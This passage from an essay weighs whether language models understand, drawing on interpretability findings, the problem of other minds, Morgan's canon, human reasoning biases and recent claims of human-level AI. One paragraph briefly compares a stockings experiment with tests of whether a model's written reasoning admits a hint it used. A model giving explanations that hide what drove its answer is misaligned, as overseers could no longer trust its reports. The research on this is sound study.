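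Beckmann and Queloz's main example of a concept is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature was active for mentions of the bridge in several languages, indirect descriptions and photographs. When researchers set it to ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude said that it was the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz hold that a feature represents something only if it has a causal role like this and the model uses it to succeed at its task, so a probe alone would not be enough for them.

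Beckmann and Queloz consider a sceptic who compares the board in Othello-GPT to a jet stream in a computer model of the climate. An expert can find the jet stream in the program's numbers, but nobody would say that the program understands jet streams. They reply that Othello-GPT's board is in a simple, readable form, that its internal layout resembles that of a real board, and that editing it changes the model's moves. The last reply is the strongest. The evidence about layout is less secure because, as they acknowledge, probes trained on a network with random parameters showed a weaker version of the same pattern.

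Bender and Koller define understanding as recovering what a speaker intends, and nobody intends anything by a list of random Othello moves. Someone who accepts their definition could therefore agree with all these findings and still deny that the models understand. Such a critic could also argue that the researchers supply the link between the models' activations and the world. Nothing in the move lists ties Othello-GPT's internal board to wooden discs rather than to a mirror image of the board, or to coloured lights that follow the same rules. A program can predict an intersection's latitude and longitude very well from the taxi model's activations, but only after researchers have trained the program on real coordinates.

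The findings are stronger evidence against the argument behind the octopus story, which was that form carries too little information for a learner to work out what lies beyond it. Networks recovered the state of an Othello board from lists of moves alone, and the street plan of Manhattan from lists of turns alone, though neither is written in the lists. A critic can still say that recovering the structure of a world isn't the same as linking words to it, but that is a narrower claim than the one the octopus was meant to support. The bridge feature makes even this claim harder to defend for models that also train on pictures, because Bender and Koller allowed that photographs could supply part of the link.

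Causal interventions could test more directly whether a model recovers a speaker's intent, which is how some critics define understanding. Someone who asks whether it is raining may want to know whether to take an umbrella. Researchers could look for activations that represent this purpose, check that they are the same when the person asks in other words or another language, and replace them with activations for a different purpose, such as deciding whether to water the garden. If the model's advice changed from umbrellas to watering while the words of the question stayed the same, the model would be using a representation of what the speaker wants. Critics who define understanding this way would then need another reason to deny that the model had understood the speaker.

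## Are people and animals held to the same standard?

People use what a colleague says and does to judge whether the colleague can reason. They don't examine the colleague's brain, and they forgive plenty of mistakes. Defenders of language models object that critics treat machines differently, dismissing a model's good answers as imitation but taking a silly one as proof that it never understood anything, even though people give silly answers too.

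Whether this is a double standard depends on what justifies the belief that other people have minds, a question philosophers call the problem of other minds.

### How do people know that others think?

You know many of your own thoughts directly, but you have to infer other people's from their behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* quotes a traditional answer from the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill. He reasoned that since other people have bodies like his and act as he does when he has feelings, they have feelings too. A standard objection is that this argument generalizes from a single case, like concluding that everyone owns a purple bow tie because you own one.

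The bow tie example comes from the philosopher Elliott Sober (2000), in *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds*, who thinks the number of cases doesn't matter. Even a thousand balls from one urn are no evidence about another urn if their contents are unrelated, but a single ball is evidence if something makes the urns alike. Likewise, your own case is evidence about someone else if a common cause makes the two of you alike, and shared ancestry is such a cause. Sober argues that we share no ancestors with computers, so our own case is arguably no evidence about them. He concludes only that we have to judge computers without this evidence, not that they lack minds.

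Sober was writing about machines that people build to behave in certain ways. A language model is more closely connected to human thought, because people's thinking produced the text it learned from. Sober allows that learning can sometimes play the same role as inheritance, as when students of one teacher come to resemble each other. But the model receives only the text, not the thinking behind it. A student who memorizes a teacher's solutions and a student who learns the teacher's method can both write solutions that resemble the teacher's.

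Another answer to the problem is that minds are the best explanation of other people's behaviour, as electrons are of many experimental results. This argument doesn't require the other to have a body like yours, so it could support belief in the minds of other species and, in principle, of machines. But whether an explanation is best depends on its rivals. For people, the rivals that the philosopher Robert Pargetter considered include God controlling everyone else like puppets. For a language model, they include recall and shortcuts, which researchers have found in real systems. The same form of argument therefore makes it nearly certain that other people have minds, but leaves open whether thinking explains many of a model's answers.

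### Morgan's canon and its critics

Psychologists who study animals have argued about this for more than a century. In 1894, the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule, now known as Morgan's canon, that nobody should attribute an action to a higher mental faculty if a lower one could explain it. According to *Lloyd Morgan's Canon*, people have long misread this as a rule in favour of simple explanations. Sober writes that Morgan thought the simplest hypothesis was that animals are just like us, and that Morgan intended the canon to counteract it.

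A researcher can mistakenly credit an animal with a faculty it lacks or deny it one it has. Sober points out that Morgan's canon reduces only the risk of the first mistake. That doesn't justify the canon, just as reducing the risk of the second wouldn't justify a rule that told researchers to assume the higher faculty. Fitzpatrick's *Against Morgan's Canon* lists the philosophers Kristin Andrews and Brian Huss among the canon's critics. In 2014 they named the second mistake "anthropectomy" and argued that nothing in the logic of statistical testing requires researchers to worry about it less than the first, anthropomorphism.

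Evolutionary reasoning sometimes supports the opposite of the canon. Suppose that people and chimpanzees inherited some behaviour from a common ancestor. If both produce it by the same mental process, that process had to evolve only once, whereas two different processes would require at least two evolutionary changes. The hypothesis that needs fewer changes is that the chimpanzee's mind works like ours. Sober adds that this argument fails if the behaviour evolved separately in each species. Some ants capture "slaves", for example, but that is no reason to think they have the motives of human slave-owners. A chatbot didn't inherit conversation from an ancestor it shares with us either, so counting evolutionary changes supports neither the critics nor the defenders.

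The philosopher Cameron Buckner distinguishes two readings of the canon in *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum*. On the stronger reading, researchers assume the lower process until someone proves it isn't enough. On the weaker one, which Buckner adopts, they stay neutral when either process could explain a result. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a more targeted use, in which researchers rule out a simple process first if they have good evidence that the species is capable of it.

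This targeted version suits language models well. Researchers have shown that BERT used shortcuts and that GPT-3 memorized products, so it is reasonable to test for both before crediting a similar model with reasoning. But the canon gives no reason to keep assuming a shortcut after good tests have excluded it. Critics also can't assume that the lower process is always available. Clatterbuck and Sober say Morgan's best argument for the canon rests partly on his assumption that any animal with a higher faculty must also have the lower one. A trained network may not fit this pattern. The network that learned to add on a circle first memorized answers, but it lost them once it had learned a general method.

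### Measuring others against an inflated picture of people

Buckner thinks that researchers who avoid seeing animals as human often make a different mistake, which he calls anthropofabulation. They define a mental ability by an exaggerated idea of what people can do, then find that animals lack it. His main example is theory of mind, the ability to work out what others see, want or believe. Chimpanzees have had some success at tasks that depend on what a rival can see, but have largely failed at similar tasks that require cooperation. The psychologist Daniel Povinelli and his colleagues deny that this is theory of mind, because they think the ability has to work across very different situations. But Povinelli concedes that people don't use such a general ability in most of their everyday dealings with others.

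As a remedy, Buckner recommends David Hume's rule that if humans and animals share a mental operation, people should explain it the same way in both. He also wants the tests to be fair. Many experiments on theory of mind compared free-living humans with captive apes, or children who had a parent nearby with young apes who did not. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* similarly argues that researchers have judged neural networks' performance with great scepticism but applied very little to how they choose and score the human performance they compare it with.

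Human reasoning looks less impressive when researchers examine it. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings on a table. The pairs were identical, but 40 per cent chose the one on the far right and only 12 per cent the one on the far left. Shoppers said they had chosen by quality. None mentioned position, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had affected them.

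This experiment has the same design as tests in which researchers give a model a hint and check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. By the standard of those tests, the shoppers' explanations were unfaithful. Buckner warns that people have sometimes read too much into such studies, and one study about stockings doesn't show that people never know their own reasons. A fairer comparison would give people and models the same questions with the same hints, then count how often their explanations mention the hints they used.

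#### Believable conclusions

People are also worse at logic than critics of language models tend to assume. Many people accept the argument that every student reads and some readers write essays, so some students write essays. It is invalid, because the readers who write essays might all be non-students. If "write essays" is replaced with "are professors", far fewer people accept the argument, although its form is the same. Psychologists call this belief bias. In a study by Jonathan Evans and colleagues, participants accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90 per cent of the time.

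*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) tested people and several language models, including versions of GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, on newly written problems of this kind. Both people and models judged arguments more accurately when logic and common belief agreed. The problems people found hard also tended to be the ones models got wrong.

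Lampinen and colleagues also used a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The solver has to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule. The right answer is D and 7, because a D on the back of the 7 would break the rule, but people often choose D and 3. They do much better if the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21 and the cards show drinks and ages. In an earlier study, fewer than half of academic mathematicians solved an abstract version. In Lampinen and colleagues' study, the human participants did no better than chance overall, and the models generally outperformed them. Most of the models also found realistic rules easier than arbitrary ones.

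These results undermine any definition of reasoning that requires the subject matter to make no difference. Højer's measure of invariance, for example, tests whether answers stay the same when the content changes but the logic does not. Many people would fail it on the argument about students and professors. A critic can still define reasoning this way, but must then accept that people often don't reason when they judge arguments.

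The shared mistakes are much weaker evidence that models and people think alike. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the models may have copied bad inferences that people wrote down. Or the models may have learned, as people perhaps do, that expecting believable conclusions usually works, since most of the text they have to predict is believable. The researchers propose changing the training data to find out which of its features cause the bias. Models and people also erred differently on Wason's puzzle, where models were less likely to pick the two cards that the rule mentions. These are old models, so the results are a poor guide to how well current ones handle logic.

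### Ability and performance

A test can measure the wrong thing even if people and machines both take it. In 2020, the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued for "species-fair" comparisons, in which researchers put people and machines under the same constraints before drawing conclusions from differences in their results. His argument uses the distinction between competence (having an ability) and performance (showing it in a particular test).

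Firestone's main examples come from image recognition, where the form of a test exaggerated the difference between people and a neural network. The network can seem to see nothing like a person does, because it confidently labels some pictures as ordinary objects when people see only meaningless patterns. But a person can call the picture meaningless, while the network has to choose from a fixed list of objects. When Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone asked people to guess which of several possible labels the network had chosen, people guessed right far more often than chance.

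The Tower of Hanoi study had a similar problem, because nobody asked people to write out 32,767 moves without a mistake. Unfair comparisons can also favour a model. A written exam that rewards wide knowledge gives an advantage to a system that has read more than any person could, and it doesn't test most of what people do with their eyes and hands.

In *Going Whole Hog*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2025) use the term "Performance–Existence Fallacy" for the mistake of treating poor performance as evidence that a system has no mental capacities. Eight-year-olds contradict themselves, make things up, and answer a question about the capital of Missouri by saying that they flew in a helicopter yesterday, yet nobody concludes that they have no thoughts. Cappelen and Dever argue that any limit on how many errors a thinker can make has to be loose enough to include such a child.

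They also discuss the objection that models fail in strange places, as if someone who could add large numbers thought that 1 + 1 was 3. People have strange failures too. A hollow mask of a face seems to bulge outwards, because human vision developed in a world where most objects do. A model's oddest errors may also occur in conditions that its training didn't prepare it for. For example, when an early version of ChatGPT failed to plan how to rearrange a few blocks, it may have been able to plan but unable to remember where each block was.

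This reply works well against the claim that one blunder proves a model has no mind, but less well against the claim that a model lacks a particular ability. A child who usually gets long division wrong has a mind, but probably can't do long division. "It can plan, but it forgets" is a useful explanation only if it leads to a prediction. If memory is the problem, a model that receives an updated list of the blocks' positions after every move should plan well. If it still fails, its defenders need another explanation or should drop the claim that it can plan.

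### The case that the burden has shifted

In early 2026, four researchers at UC San Diego argued in *Nature* that language models have already reached human-level general intelligence. They were the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and David Danks, who works on data science and philosophy. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their starting definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. It also quotes their point that when we judge other people, "we do not attempt to peer inside their heads to verify understanding". People infer understanding from conversation and problem-solving as the evidence builds up, and the four think machines should be judged the same way.

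According to Erika Johnson's account for the university, they divided the evidence into three levels. A system reaches the first by holding an adequate conversation, and the second by performing like an expert, with gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third requires revolutionary discoveries. They judged that the best models had reached the first two levels, and noted that few people reach the third. They also rejected several conditions they think people impose only on machines. Nobody requires a person to know everything, for instance, and the physicist Stephen Hawking's intelligence didn't depend on his ability to move.

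If they are right, critics now have to explain why evidence that is more than enough for a person isn't enough for a model. But Chen and his colleagues define general intelligence as an ability to perform tasks. In a comment on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that a big enough lookup table would meet this definition without being intelligent, which is Block's argument. Chen and his colleagues can reply that nobody could build the table, but that rules out only pure recall, and a model could still rely on shortcuts.

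Cappelen and Dever go further than the *Nature* comment. They start from the everyday observation that ChatGPT understands and answers questions. From this they infer that it has knowledge and intentions, because something that answers questions correctly usually knows the answers, and something that acts usually has intentions. They continue in this way until they conclude that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent. They present this as an argument from evidence, not a definition of mind, so thought experiments such as Block's table don't refute it. If you find Jones holding a knife over a corpse, they say, the mere possibility that he is innocent doesn't make him less likely to be the murderer.

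Their defence of the starting point is weaker. They argue that people are superb at detecting minds because hardly anyone mistakes a tree for a thinker or a friend for an object. But that record comes from experience with trees, animals and other people, not with machines trained to write like people. Similarly, someone who finds Jones with a knife should be much slower to call the police if they are on a film set. People also confided in the chatbot ELIZA, which shows that their ability to detect minds can fail.

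Cappelen and Dever accept that ELIZA had no understanding, but they think language models are so much more flexible that their imitation of understanding has become real understanding. They imagine a mathematician who, like Clever Hans, works by watching his audience. If their eyes light up when he starts to draw a line, he continues it, and in this way he proves lemmas and then theorems. At some point, they say, he is just a mathematician. It seems more accurate to say that he and the audience do mathematics together, because he couldn't do it alone. Whether a language model is like him depends on what it can do without guidance.

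Simon Goldstein and B. A. Levinstein defend a weaker claim in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024). They argue that language models meet five conditions that philosophers have placed on mental representation, such as that an internal state must carry information about the world and help to cause behaviour. They also answer the objection that a model trained on text has no contact with what the text is about. A low barometer reading represents a coming storm even though it doesn't cause the storm or result from it, since falling air pressure causes both. Similarly, a model may be able to represent cats through text that cats helped to cause. But Goldstein and Levinstein think that beliefs and desires also require stable tendencies to act, and they found the evidence that models have these tendencies suggestive but inconclusive.

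### One standard, different evidence

Maudlin's other objection to the *Nature* comment is that fair treatment can take into account what you know about where an answer came from. In a grocery shop, you can recognise fruit at a glance. If you learned that many people had spent years making objects that look like fruit, and that the shop might stock them, a glance would no longer be enough. Checking more closely wouldn't be bias against the fruit, because you would be applying the same standard with more information.

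Humanlike answers are weaker evidence of thought in a language model than in a person, because training on human text makes such answers likely whether or not there is thought behind them. Suppose you credit a student or a model with understanding a subject once the probability exceeds 95 per cent, and you start from even odds for both. Each would pass an exam with probability 0.9 if they understood the subject. Without understanding it, a student would pass with probability 0.01, but a model trained on thousands of similar exams might pass with probability 0.45. A pass then raises the probability of understanding to about 99 per cent for the student and 67 per cent for the model, so only the student meets the 95 per cent standard.

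The pharmacologist Alfredo Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, takes this reply too far. He argues that a model's behaviour is sufficiently explained by the fact that developers optimized it to predict tokens, so we need not suppose that it understands anything. But this explains how the network got its parameters, not how it uses them to reach an answer. Natural selection explains how people came to have brains, and nobody thinks that this makes reasoning unnecessary to explain what brains do. Vannacci would accept evidence of intelligence only if a system's known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour. People might fail that test too, once neuroscientists had explained the brain. Cappelen and Dever call this kind of argument the "just an X" fallacy, and compare it to saying that a van Gogh is just pigment in oil.

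The objection that a model learned its answers from training data also applies only to answers that the data could make likely. If examiners replace the familiar exam with problems unlike any published ones, the model's chance of passing without understanding might also fall to 0.01. Its pass would then be as strong evidence of understanding as the student's. Critics who still gave it less weight would need to name another explanation, such as a hint from the examiners, or admit to a double standard.

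The same reasoning applies to people. Maudlin notes that a person's answers are good evidence of intelligence only if the person isn't getting them from a phone. An essay that a student writes at home is now weaker evidence of understanding than it was before chatbots, even if every word is the student's own. To learn more, a teacher can ask the student questions that nobody prepared for, as Turing recommended for machines.
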